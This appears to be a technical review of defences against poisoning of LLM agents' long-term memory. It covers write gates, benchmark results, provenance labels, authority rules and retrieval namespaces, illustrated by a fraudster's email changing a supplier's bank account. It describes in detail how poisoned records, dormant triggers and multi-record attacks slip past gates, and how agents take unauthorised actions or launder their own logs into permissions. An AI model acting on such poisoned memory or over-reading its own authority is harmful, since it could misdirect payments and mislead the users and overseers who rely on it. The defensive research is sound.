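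*AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lists four paths into memory: user input, tool results, messages between agents, and the merging or summarising of existing records. Checking only user input leaves the other three open. Unit 42's text came through two of them, arriving as a tool result and becoming a record through a summary. AWS recommends checking material before saving it as an event, and again before turning events into long-term records. The second check is important because, as Pulipaka and colleagues point out, some memory managers write only after the conversation, when a defence that works during it can no longer catch the write.

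### What a gate has to go on

The gates in the table below judge a record by its content. Other gates, which the next section covers, judge it by its origin.

| Gate | Information available at writing | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and typed operations | The form of the record, and whether the records it refers to exist | Whether the content is true |
| Consistency check | The new record and trusted records on the same subject | Which of two conflicting records is right |
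| Novelty score | How much the record differs from existing memory | Whether a familiar-looking record is false |
| Model as judge | The record, a label for its source and a summary of existing memory | Facts outside memory |
| User confirmation | The record as displayed, and whatever the user happens to know | Facts the user hasn't checked |

None of these gates has access to the later request that will bring the record back.

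**Fixed rules and typed operations.** The software can limit a model to a few memory operations instead of letting it rewrite its memory freely. *Memory-R2* (2026) uses four: insert, update, delete and no change. Ordinary code can check each one. In *Verifiable Memory* (2026), the code confirms that each operation has all its arguments and refers only to existing records, and a failed operation leaves the memory unchanged. The system in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) holds every edit in a staging area until it passes its checks. These checks also catch accidental errors, such as an edit that drops the reference to its evidence.

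*Membrane* (2026) also restricts the model to writing the content of a record, while fixed code sets the fields that determine how much weight the record gets later. Even a model under an attacker's control couldn't mark its own record as especially reliable. Like a schema, these checks can't establish that a record is true, and *Verifiable Memory* explicitly separates them from any judgement of meaning.

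**Consistency.** A consistency check compares the proposed record with records the agent already trusts. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, built a simple version that scores a new record x against each trusted record m:

r(x, m) = min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u)

Here a measures the overlap in wording, s indicates whether the two records give different addresses or similar identifiers, and u indicates whether x contains words such as "replace" or "switch". The gate rejects x if its highest score is above 0.58. The gate needs trusted records to compare x with, so it admits the agent's original background records without checking them.

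**Novelty.** Gao and colleagues' novelty filter asks only how unusual a record looks:

r(x) = 0.55n + 0.25q + 0.20e

where n is the share of words that don't appear in trusted memory, q measures how new the record's addresses and identifiers are, and e indicates suspicious external content. The filter rejects records that score above 0.68.

Gao and colleagues also used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge each proposed record. The model received the record, a label for the record's source and a shortened summary of existing memory. It checked for suspicious instructions, unsafe changes to the agent's procedures, and manipulated addresses or credentials, then returned a risk score.

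Some developers skip the separate judge and tell the agent itself to ignore any instruction in outside content to save something. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this with automatically optimised wording. On Kimi K2.6, the attacker's records reached memory in 6.2% of cases, rising to 64.6% once the attacker had adapted to the defence. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none reached memory in either test. How well written rules work therefore depends heavily on the model, and a developer who changes models would have to test them again.

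### How well the gates worked in MemPoison

MemPoison has 1,227 cases, each with ordinary background records, one or more poisoned records, and a later request to which the right and wrong answers are known. Gao and colleagues ran them on ten models and three memory designs: one that keeps whole chunks of text, one that splits text into separate facts, and one that keeps both the text and summaries of it. The cases cover three kinds of poisoning:

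- Single-record poisoning (353 cases) puts the harmful claim in one record.
- Combined poisoning (253 cases) spreads it over several records that each look harmless.
- Dormant poisoning (621 cases) uses a record that has its harmful effect only in a certain later context.

Without a defence, 62.55% of responses matched the attacker's intended answer. The rate ranged from 56.58% when memory split chunks into facts to 67.91% when it kept them whole, so changing the memory design helped only modestly. The rate also varied little between models, from 54.67% for GPT-4o to 66.87% for GPT-5, with no sign that more capable models were safer.

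The table shows the share of corrupted responses under each defence. PromptGuard is Meta's first Prompt Guard, the classifier filter described earlier. Here it screens proposed records.

| Defence | All cases | Single record | Combined | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Novelty filter | 43.39% | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% |
| PromptGuard | 27.65% | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% |
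| Consistency check | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Model as judge | 17.84% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| Combination | 10.70% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

The judge outperformed the consistency check overall largely because half the cases were dormant, and it was much better against those. The consistency check was much better against single records. If the three kinds of case counted equally, the two gates would be almost level, at 17.9% and 18.4%.

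The combination uses both the consistency check and the novelty filter, but it also ranks records from less trusted sources lower at retrieval, so its 10.70% is not the result of write gates alone.

Gao and colleagues label responses with a fixed formula based on matching words. Among the responses the formula labeled corrupted, human labelers agreed on 193 and found another 63 ambiguous. The absolute rates are therefore probably too high, though the comparisons between gates should be less affected.

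The main test also uses small memories. With two models and two widely used memory systems, increasing the history from 50 to 500 records lowered the corruption rate by 11 to 25 percentage points, to between 39% and 44%. The poisoned record and the useful ones then competed with more records for retrieval, and accuracy without an attack also fell, by up to 7.6 points.

The use of static attacks probably makes the gates look better than they are, and the test with Kimi K2.6 suggests how much an adaptive attacker might gain. But human reviewers had removed many cases in which the poisoning was too obvious, so the results exclude many easy catches.

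### Why combined and dormant records get through

A gate that judges records one at a time computes a score g(x) for each record x and rejects it if the score exceeds a threshold t. In combined poisoning the harm depends on the whole set of records. It is possible for

g(x₁) < t, g(x₂) < t and g(x₃) < t

even though the agent will do something harmful when it reads x₁, x₂ and x₃ together. Lowering t until the gate rejects one of them would also reject honest records that resemble it.

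Comparing each new record with existing memory helps only partly. Gao and colleagues' gates processed the records in the order they arrived, so the last one could in principle have revealed the pattern. But the gates compared it with memory to find contradictions or unusual content, and the records in such a set can agree with each other. To catch the set, a gate would have to check what the agent might conclude from every relevant combination of records, and the number of combinations rises quickly as memory grows. A memory of 500 records contains more than 20 million sets of three.

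Some of the apparent protection against combined poisoning came from chance at retrieval. Each request retrieved only three records, and the attack needed its full set of records to be retrieved together. In 38.59% of combined cases run with a write gate, the full set entered memory but wasn't retrieved together. When Gao and colleagues had the undefended agents retrieve more records per request, combined poisoning became much more successful. A developer who lets an agent retrieve more records could therefore lose this protection without changing the gate.

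Dormant records escape for a different reason, which is that their effect depends on a future request. Gao and colleagues measured this by removing the poisoned record from the retrieved set and running the request again. If Δ is the resulting drop in how closely the response matches the attacker's goal, then

activation shift = Δ(trigger context) − Δ(ordinary context)

The average shift was 0.242, and the average drop in the trigger context was 0.414. The drop in ordinary contexts was therefore about 0.17, so these records still had an effect outside their trigger, though a much weaker one.

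*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues that a dormant record contains nothing detectable when the agent writes it, and proposes a gate based on the record's origin instead. The MemPoison results don't support a claim that strong. With the judge model, which saw no later requests, corruption caused by dormant records fell from 76.72% to 19.23%, so many of those records must have contained something suspicious. For instance, a conditional instruction about where to send a report can look odd even before the condition is met. The claim is more convincing for records that would be ordinary if they were true.

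### What gates cost in ordinary use

A gate that rejects every record keeps out poisoned ones, but it also makes memory nearly useless. Gao and colleagues tested this on tasks that require the agent to remember a legitimate update. Only 3.70% of responses were corrupted, and those presumably matched the attacker's goal by chance. But the agents answered just 2.20% of requests correctly after a legitimate update.

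In practice, gates also reject some legitimate records. Gao and colleagues set their adjustable thresholds to keep about 85% of harmless records in a separate sample, so about 15% of legitimate records could be lost in use. In their main test, accuracy without an attack fell only slightly, from 94.40% to between 93.27% and 94.02% for the defences in the table. However, this is weak evidence about the consistency and novelty gates, because they admitted all the background records needed for those tasks without checking them.

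*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how four memory defences affect performance when no attacker is present. The tests used 255 questions about five long conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark for conversational memory, with each conversation cut to 150 turns. Bhowmik ran every condition three times.

| Defence | When it acts | Harmless items blocked | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns for injection phrases | Writing | 0% of turns | 0% |
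| Rejecting turns that don't come from the user | Writing | 0% of turns | 0% |
| A model that looks for suspicious turns | Writing | 0.4% of turns | 1.5% |
| A model that rejects untrustworthy memories | Retrieval | 2.2% of memories judged | 3.0% |

Using all four defences together increased token use by 4.5%. None of them detectably reduced accuracy, although the study was too small to rule out a loss of one or two percentage points. The agent scored 4.7 points higher when a model screened turns as they were written to memory. Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit, because blocking one turn changes what the agent stores afterwards, and random variation alone moved the score for one conversation by up to nine points.

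The defence at retrieval was the most disruptive. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 such decisions found only two justified by the memory's content. It had only short extracted memories to judge, whereas the check at writing had the whole turn and the speaker's identity. The two checks also used different instructions, so timing may not fully explain the difference, but the result is a reason to check a record while its source is still available.

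Bhowmik's 0.4% is encouraging but probably underestimates the rate for the accounts assistant. The model blocked the same three turns in every run, so the figure rests on three decisions out of 750. LoCoMo's conversations also contain no business documents. The benchmark doesn't record where each turn came from, so the gate that rejects outside content had nothing to reject, whereas nearly everything worth remembering in an accounts inbox comes from outside.

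Nobody has shown that a single gate achieves both Bhowmik's 0.4% and MemPoison's 17.84%. The two studies used different models, instructions and thresholds, and Gao and colleagues' judge also had a summary of existing memory, so the two figures together don't show that a judge model gives that much protection with that little downside.

### Asking the user

Asking the user to confirm a write may avoid these problems, since the user may know things the software doesn't, but only if the user knows what the approval covers. Dash and colleagues tested attacks that relied on the user's ordinary "yes" during a conversation. These attacks got the attacker's record into memory in 67.89% of cases on OpenClaw and 76.00% on Hermes, compared with 18.25% and 42.67% for plain commands to save something.

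These tests show that software shouldn't treat a "yes" in conversation as permission to write to memory. A better design would display the exact record and require a separate action, such as clicking a button, that no text in the conversation can perform. Neither platform showed the user a separate confirmation screen in the tests, so the figures don't measure how well one would work.

Even then, the user may approve a harmful record. MemPoison includes only cases whose injected content human reviewers judged to look harmless on the surface, and a busy user would have less time than those reviewers. In combined poisoning, the user would see each plausible record separately, perhaps days apart.

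Asking users to confirm every memory would also produce too many requests. In Bhowmik's undefended runs, the memory system stored between 162 and 253 memories per 150 turns, so a user would face more than one request per turn on average and would probably start approving them without reading. When the system writes summaries after a session ends, as in Unit 42's demonstration, the user may already have left. Confirmation is more practical for a few types of record with serious consequences, while the rest wait in a queue or go through an automatic gate.

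### Removing a bad record

No gate in these studies stopped every attack while leaving memory usable, so the company also needs a way to repair its memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 310 attacks from the memory write to its consequences, and separately tested whether the agent could remove the bad record when a user asked it to clean up. The tests covered 24 configurations of two agent platforms, four memory systems and three models, with no added write gate.

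On average, the malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases and caused the intended consequence in 50.3%. Most of the remaining attacks failed because the agent retrieved the record but didn't adopt it. These rates assume that the content has already reached the agent, in some cases as a direct message from the user, so they overestimate what an outsider who can only send email could achieve.

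Repair often damaged good records. The agents removed or neutralised the bad content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but they also preserved all the legitimate records they were supposed to keep in only 56.1%. A company that checked only whether the bad record had gone would overestimate how well the repair had worked. A careless clean-up of the accounts assistant's memory could delete a genuine warning about a supplier along with the fraudster's note.

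Repair rates depended on the agent and model as well as the memory system. A-MEM, which stores linked notes, had both the best repair rate in the study (93.26%, on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5) and the worst (21.23%, on Hermes with DeepSeek V4 Pro). Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per configuration, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A company would have to test repair on the exact combination it uses, and keeping earlier versions of the memory would let it restore what was lost if the agent deleted too much.

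Chen and colleagues also describe a mistake that a gate could easily miss. A supplier's document gives payment instructions that apply only until 30 June. The agent saves the instructions without the end date, and in July it pays an obsolete account. A gate that checks only the finished record can't detect the missing date. It would have to compare the record with the document, which is another reason to run the check while the document is still in the context.

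### A gate for the false bank account

Suppose the fraudster's email gives new bank details for Alder Paper, and the accounts assistant proposes to update its note on the supplier. The fixed rules allow the change because it is a valid update to an existing record and the account number has eight digits.

The consistency check does better. If half of the wording overlaps with the old note (a = 0.5), the account numbers conflict (s = 1) and the new note says that the details have changed (u = 1), the score is

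0.45 × 0.5 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.775

which is above the limit of 0.58, so the gate rejects the update. This works only if the developer has included account numbers among the identifiers that the gate compares. Otherwise s is 0, the score falls to 0.425, and the gate admits the record. An honest supplier's new details would also score 0.775, and for a new supplier there would be no old number to contradict.

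The novelty filter would probably miss the change. If one word in ten is new (n = 0.1) and the account number counts as a completely new identifier (q = 1), the score is

0.55 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.305

or less than half the limit of 0.68. The assistant's memory is full of bank details, so one more account number hardly stands out. This may also explain why the novelty filter barely reduced single-record poisoning in MemPoison.

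A judge model might well detect that an email changes where money goes, but it cannot check who owns the account. A user who sees a confirmation screen cannot check this either unless they call the supplier.

The gate is therefore useful for detecting important changes, but it shouldn't decide which account number is right. AWS recommends sending doubtful records to a queue for human review, together with their source, the time and the session. For the accounts assistant, the old account number would stay in force while an employee called Alder Paper on a phone number already on file. Honest suppliers would wait a day or so for a new account number to take effect, but they rarely change banks.

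As with the invoice email, it would be even safer to take account numbers only from the company's supplier records, whatever the notes contain. The assistant could still note that an email had announced new bank details, as long as the note stayed linked to that email, because this would be true whoever sent it.

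## Tracking where a memory came from

A gate can check who supplied a note and what notes from that source may authorise, instead of evaluating the note's content. For example, an email about new bank details shouldn't be able to authorise a payment by itself.

To track where a memory came from, the software needs to store a provenance label with each record. This field shows the information's source and what it was derived from. It has to be separate from the record's text so that neither an attacker nor the model that writes the memory can change it.

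Researchers have paid relatively little attention to what a record may authorise. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents with persistent memory in *Always-On Agents*. Only 72 addressed what permits a record to influence an action, compared with 160 that addressed how records are revised or forgotten. They also warn that the dominant methods for condensing memories discard source information, which the agent needs most when someone later challenges a fact.

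### The authority rule

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, describe a system called PPMF that gives every source a level of authority. From lowest to highest, the levels are unknown sources, outside text, trusted tools, the user's history, the user's recorded confirmations, and the system itself. If a model derives a claim q from sources o₁ to oₙ, then

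authority(q) ≤ min{authority(o₁), ..., authority(oₙ)}

so a derived claim has no more authority than its least trusted source. Rewording the claim doesn't raise its authority. Only an event recorded by the software can do that, such as the user clicking a button to confirm a particular payment.

Suppose the user tells the accounts assistant that Alder Paper allows 30 days for payment, and an email from the supplier gives a new account number. The assistant merges the two into one note: "Alder Paper allows 30 days and uses account 40718823." The 30-day term keeps the authority of a user's statement, but the account number has only the authority of outside text because it came from the email.

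The result would be the same if the user had said, "Alder Paper's bank details are in their latest email." The account number would depend on both the user's statement and the email, so the lower of the two levels would apply. The user has said where to find the number but hasn't vouched for it.

PPMF checks these levels when the agent proposes an action. Outside text is enough to support a search, and the user's history is enough to reopen a saved workflow. Payments, outgoing emails, deletions and password changes need a recorded confirmation. Ordinary code matches the details of the proposed action, such as the account number, with the memories that could have supplied them, and applies the trust level of the least trusted match. The assistant therefore can't pay the new account based on the note, even if the user has confirmed other facts about Alder Paper.

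The rule also covers tool output. Even if a document converter is completely trustworthy, the text it produces from a supplier's invoice still comes from an outside source.

### How summaries lose the source

At the end of a session, a model might condense the email into the note "Alder Paper's account number is 40718823." The note repeats the email's claim accurately but omits its source. A month later, it looks just like a note based on the user's own statement. This can happen without an attacker, although an attacker can benefit from it.

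In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often it happens. They built 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim and led to the same later task, but in one the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from a source that couldn't authorise the task, such as a third party's report. They combined seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, five adapted from existing memory systems.

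In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one unauthorised claim became a memory that appeared to have more authority than its source. The remaining combination avoided this only because it stored none of the claims. On average, the models left out 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, stored 17.8% with too much apparent authority, and stored 8.2% with their limits intact. About two-thirds of the stored claims therefore appeared to have too much authority.

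Forgetting therefore hid much of the problem. When Zhan and colleagues told the models to keep the claim, the share of claims stored with too much authority rose to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim cut this to 9.9%, with almost no loss of retention. That is a large improvement for a change in wording, but not a complete fix.

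An agent can also mistake its own records for permission. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) fed an agent's log of its decisions back into its memory over three rounds. The model that maintained the memory created 171 permission records supported only by the log, compared with 4 when the log entries had neutral content. In the same way, a note that the accounts assistant paid an account last month could become a standing permission to pay it.

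It helps to store a third party's claim as a claim rather than as a fact. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) tested memory systems on simulated chats and emails that contained planted false claims. A system that recorded who made each claim produced no unsupported assertions in 42 trials, and neither did a raw transcript that kept the original context. Systems that reduced claims to plain facts failed some trials. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because the 42 trials repeated only 14 questions and the attacks didn't adapt.

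### Checking the label when the agent acts

Spencer measured what agents said in their answers, but an agent that correctly reports "according to an email" may still act on the email. Two studies suggest that describing the source in the memory's text does little to prevent this.

Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a memory and a task that depended on it, and varied how much information the models had about the memory's source. In the table, an unauthorised action is one that a model took based on a claim that didn't permit it.

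| What the model received | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with both its source and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

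With the claim alone, the models acted about equally often with and without authority, since they couldn't tell the two cases apart. The general warning halved both rates. Describing the source in the text helped only slightly, but an explicit label helped a lot.

The label apparently worked only if the model followed it, since no code enforced it. When the models received the claim with a label but no description of its source, six of them took unauthorised actions in at most 1.7% of cases, but GPT-5.4 mini did so in 33.1%. Labels that code doesn't enforce therefore work much better on some models than on others, as do written rules about what to save.

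Xu and colleagues tested what happens when summaries keep their provenance but nothing checks it when the agent acts. On one set of cases with memories written by Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the attack success rate was 86.7% with ordinary summaries and 96.7% with summaries that described their sources. With Llama3-8B, it was 100% for both. On cases based on AgentDojo, it rose from 8.3% with ordinary summaries to 21.9% with summaries that described their sources. Only one set of cases showed no successful attacks, which Xu and colleagues attribute to how they converted the data. The summaries that described their sources may have preserved more of the attacker's content as well.

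None of these attacks succeeded against the complete system. The next table gives results from two other tests. One had 30 attacks and 12 legitimate actions, and the other ran on a local web server with 20 attacks and 5 legitimate actions. On the server, an attack counted only if it changed something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file.

| Defence | Attack success, written cases | Legitimate actions completed, written cases | Attack success, web server | Legitimate actions completed, web server |
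|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Filter for injection phrases | 93.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Filter for risky content | 20.0% | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| Check at action, without reliable provenance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPMF | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The check and the labels work only when used together. Without labels, the check had no evidence that the user had confirmed anything, so it blocked every legitimate action too. The filters in this comparison matched fixed words and phrases, and a trained classifier might have done better.

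PPMF's perfect scores follow almost directly from how the test defines an attack. Every attack was a high-risk action without a recorded confirmation, every legitimate action had one, and PPMF allows high-risk actions only with a confirmation. The results show that the code matched actions to the right memories in these cases, but not how often real users would have confirmed the actions they wanted or how much extra work the confirmations would cause.

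Zhan and colleagues tested a complete memory system, which gives a better idea of the effect on ordinary tasks. After the agent had written its memories, a model identified the message that best supported each one, and fixed code labelled the memory with the role of that message's author. The labels reduced unauthorised actions from 59 in 350 cases to none, while completed authorised tasks went from 139 to 140 out of 350. Most of the failed tasks failed with or without labels, partly because the agent had not retained the information it needed.

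On the 70 pairs that weren't used to choose the models, unauthorised actions fell from 10 to none, though a true rate of about 4% could also produce that result. The labelling model also reads the outside text, so an attacker who adapts to it might cause it to name the wrong message as the source. Recording the source as each message arrives would avoid that risk.

### Poison that contains no instructions

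Labels can also influence which memories the agent reads. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's company. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark with answers hidden in long chat histories. Karunanidhi added three false statements per question, 360 in all, or about 1.2% of the stored records. These were ordinary sentences that contained no instructions, and nobody had refined them against the system.

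Correct answers fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. Aegis screens the content of every new memory record, but it rejected none of the 360.

The false statements got through because nothing in their wording distinguished them from true ones, not because the screening was generally weak. In its strongest configuration, the screening caught 83.2% of indirect injections and 74.1% of direct ones. It wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks, and at most 0.1% of ordinary text. The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2% with a false positive rate of 1.5%, but that rate belongs to a configuration that omitted the final language-model check and caught only 62.0% of indirect injections.

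Aegis also uses provenance when it ranks memories for retrieval. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score is

score = wₛs + wₜt

where s is the memory's similarity to the question and t is its trust value, which is 0 for untrusted sources and 0.7 for the agent's own conversations. An untrusted memory ranks above a trusted one if its advantage in similarity is greater than

0.7wₜ / wₛ

This margin is 0.175 with the default weights (wₜ = 0.15 and wₛ = 0.60). The false statements echoed the questions' wording and had an advantage of 0.32, so accuracy rose only to 31.7%, or 37% of the original usefulness, and that small rise could easily be chance. Karunanidhi then raised wₜ to 0.35 and lowered wₛ to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 47.5%, or 56% of the original usefulness.

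The stronger setting had a serious side effect, which appeared when Karunanidhi changed which genuine records had an untrusted label.

| Contents of memory | Accuracy, provenance ignored | Accuracy, stronger weight |
|---|---|---|
| False statements, with all genuine records trusted | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False statements, with some irrelevant genuine records untrusted | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No false statements, but the records with the answers untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

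In the last case, the ranking removed every record with an answer for all 120 questions. The agent usually said it didn't know, which is better than giving a false answer, but the memory had become almost useless even without an attack. The 70.0% also makes the result look better than it is, because the stronger weight removed irrelevant records along with the false ones.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight in this kind of score works well, and suggests instead limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources. Nobody has tested such a limit yet. The conclusion is based on one memory system and two weights, so a weight between those two might work somewhat better, although judging by the arithmetic it would probably face the same trade-off.

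An authority check avoids the worst of this because the agent can read an untrusted record but can't use it to authorise a payment. The accounts assistant could still report what Alder Paper's email contains. But a false record can still lead to a false answer when the user only asks a question, because there is no payment to block.

### What Louck's guarantee covers

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck proposes a stricter design called TMA-NM, with a machine-checked guarantee. When a record arrives, the software assigns it an origin based on the channel it came through. Anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, including the agent's own summaries and the output of trusted tools that processed the text.

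If an important value, such as an account number, came from an untrusted memory, the software allows an action that uses it only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user authorises that exact action. Ten emails that agree with one another don't count as confirmation, because all of them are untrusted. The user's authorisation works once, and changing the account or amount cancels it.

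Louck described this design in TLA⁺, a language for specifying a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A program then checked every state the model could reach with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming sources. An untrusted record did not cause a consequential action without the required confirmation or authorisation in any of the 3,270 states. When Louck removed the step that labels records as they are written, the program found a violation. This proves that the label is necessary in this model, but not that every defence needs one.

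The program also checked that no single step can break the rule from any state that meets certain conditions, including states the system would never reach. Louck argues by hand that this extends the result to any number of memories and sessions, but a computer has not checked that argument.

The guarantee covers only the authorisation rule. It assumes that the origin labels are correct, the attacker doesn't control the user's authorisations, the confirming sources are trustworthy and independent, and the software knows which memory supplied a value. In some of Louck's tests, the software identified the memory by comparing text, and Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade this by disguising the value. The guarantee doesn't cover false answers that don't lead to a consequential action.

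The experiments agree with the model. With eight language models and no defence, direct attacks succeeded 84% of the time, and attacks that obscured their origin succeeded 68%. A defence that followed links between records stopped the direct attacks but allowed 47% of the others. TMA-NM stopped all of them and allowed every legitimate action that had enough confirmation. Louck wrote simplified versions of the competing defences, so these results are not a direct test of the published systems.

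The independence of confirming sources matters as much as their number. When an attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, attacks succeeded 67% of the time. The success rate was the same when the two sources shared underlying data but the software counted them separately, and it fell to zero when the software counted them as one. For example, if a company's payment system and supplier database list the same account number because one copied it from the other, they provide only one confirmation.

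### Wrong labels and strict labels

Every system of this kind depends on the first label being correct. Xu and colleagues tested PPMF with deliberate errors. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Missing labels were safer because the software treated unlabeled content as untrusted. With 20% of the provenance missing, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81.4% of legitimate actions.

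Pasted text is a harder case. Zhan and colleagues' policy gives full authority to anything in the user's messages. If an employee pastes the fraudster's email into the chat and asks the assistant to remember it, the account number gets the user's authority, even if the employee never checked it. The label would show who sent the message but not who wrote the text. PPMF's separate level for recorded confirmations reduces this danger, because an earlier message alone can't authorize a payment, but it doesn't help if the employee trusts the email and also confirms the payment.

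A correctly labelled record from an authorised person can also be wrong. Cerruti and colleagues studied this problem without an attacker, in simulated procurement, cybersecurity and finance work. One model maintained a memory of who could do what as permissions changed, and another used that memory to decide on requests. In one example, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a vendor, then narrows the permission to lunches. An unofficial company record later lists the vendor under lunches and refreshments, and the first model records the wider category as permitted. When the memory wrongly showed that an action was permitted, the second model took the action in 99.0% of trials. After a correction to the memory, it did so in only 1 of 390 trials.

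The researchers then tried a filter that kept a permission only if every source it cited had the authority to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but completed legitimate actions fell from 93.1% to 53.2%. The filter removed genuine permissions that also cited a colleague who couldn't grant them. It also kept some false ones, because a record can cite the right manager but misstate the permission's limits or omit that the manager later withdrew it.

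If the least-trusted-source rule applied to the whole merged note about Alder Paper, the email would take away the authority of the user's statement about 30 days as well as that of the account number. Zhan and colleagues tested an even coarser version, in which every memory got the lowest level of any source in the session. Unauthorised actions fell to 5.1%, but so did authorised ones. Labelling each claim separately avoids much of this loss, though the software then has to determine which source supports which claim.

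Cerruti and colleagues had more success rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three batches of messages. Averaged over the three kinds of work, unauthorised actions fell from 27.7% to 4.3%, while completed legitimate actions rose from 94.5% to 96.0%. However, the model that wrote the memory had to read up to three times as much text. In one procurement test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

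Strict labels also delay payments to an honest supplier's new account until an employee has checked the account by phone. The software should then record the employee's confirmation as a new source for that account number. Marking the whole email as trusted would give the same authority to claims the employee hadn't checked.

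## Restricting what the agent can retrieve

Namespace-scoped retrieval restricts which records an agent can search, whereas a provenance label limits what the agent may do with a record after finding it. Without namespaces, the search usually doesn't depend on who wrote the record.

### How a search picks its records

Most agents search their stores by meaning. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, in two steps. First, a model called an encoder turns the query Q into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each text T in the store has a vector too, and the software scores the text by

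s(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

where f and g are the encoders for queries and texts, and Sim measures how similar the two vectors are. The k texts with the highest scores go into the context window. In the second step, the language model writes its answer with those texts in view.

The score doesn't depend on who wrote a text or whether it is true. Suppose the accounts assistant searches for Alder Paper's bank details. The company's own supplier record, which also covers discounts and delivery addresses, might score 0.84, while a stranger's document scores 0.91 and ranks first.

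Zou and colleagues planted five texts per target question in a database of 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The attacker couldn't read the database or query the language model or encoder, but did have to know the question in advance. That is a real restriction in general, but a weak one for an accounts assistant, because anyone can guess that it will look up a supplier's bank details.

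Later work has made the attack look easier. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports success on several datasets with a single planted text per question. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tests five newer models in 15 attack scenarios each. The attacks succeeded in 7 scenarios with GPT-5.3 and 14 with Llama 4. Fifteen scenarios are too few for a precise estimate (the true rate for GPT-5.3 could plausibly be from 21% to 73%), but the attacks clearly still work on newer models.

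Defences that try to recognise or outweigh planted texts have a mixed record. Zou and colleagues tried paraphrasing and a check for improbable wording, and neither was sufficient. According to *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), a 2025 benchmark of thirteen attacks and seven defences found RAG systems broadly susceptible. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without each defence. The defences prevented some attacks, but they also introduced the attacker's answer in cases where it hadn't appeared without them, which an overall attack success rate doesn't show.

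### Filtering before and after the search

Namespace-scoped retrieval changes which texts can compete for a place in the context. It returns the k texts with the highest s(Q, T) among those for which

ns(T) ∈ A(u, t)

where ns(T) is the text's namespace, or partition of the store, and A(u, t) is the set of namespaces allowed for user u on task t. If the assistant may look for bank details only in the supplier records, which a few finance employees can edit, the stranger's document could score 0.99 and still not appear.

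Some systems instead search the whole store and then discard the results the user may not see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the easiest approach to build and the weakest. The forbidden text has already left the store, so a single fault in the filter can expose it to the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, cites a measurement in which this approach exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries.

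Filtering afterwards also loses results the user should get. Suppose 200 customers keep similar invoices in one store, and the software fetches the top 25 results before filtering. If every customer's invoices are equally likely to appear, the chance that none of the 25 belongs to the customer who asked is

(199/200)²⁵ ≈ 88%

and that customer would usually get no results at all. Real queries tend to contain a name or a number that favours the right records, so the loss would normally be smaller.

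*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) measured this loss on synthetic data. With 100 passages in the store, filtering after the search left all the relevant passages in the top five, a recall of 1.000. Recall fell to 0.100 with 1,000 passages, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. Databases that applied the filter during the search kept recall at 1.000.

A developer may not know whether a database filters during the search or after it. Arceo and Narsing recommend pgvector, a PostgreSQL extension, as a tool that filters during the search, but *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) gives it as an example of filtering afterwards. The behavior probably depends on the version and index type, so the developer would have to test the exact configuration.

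A filter that runs after the search can leak information even if it works perfectly. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) reports that response times and the filtered responses can reveal hidden records.

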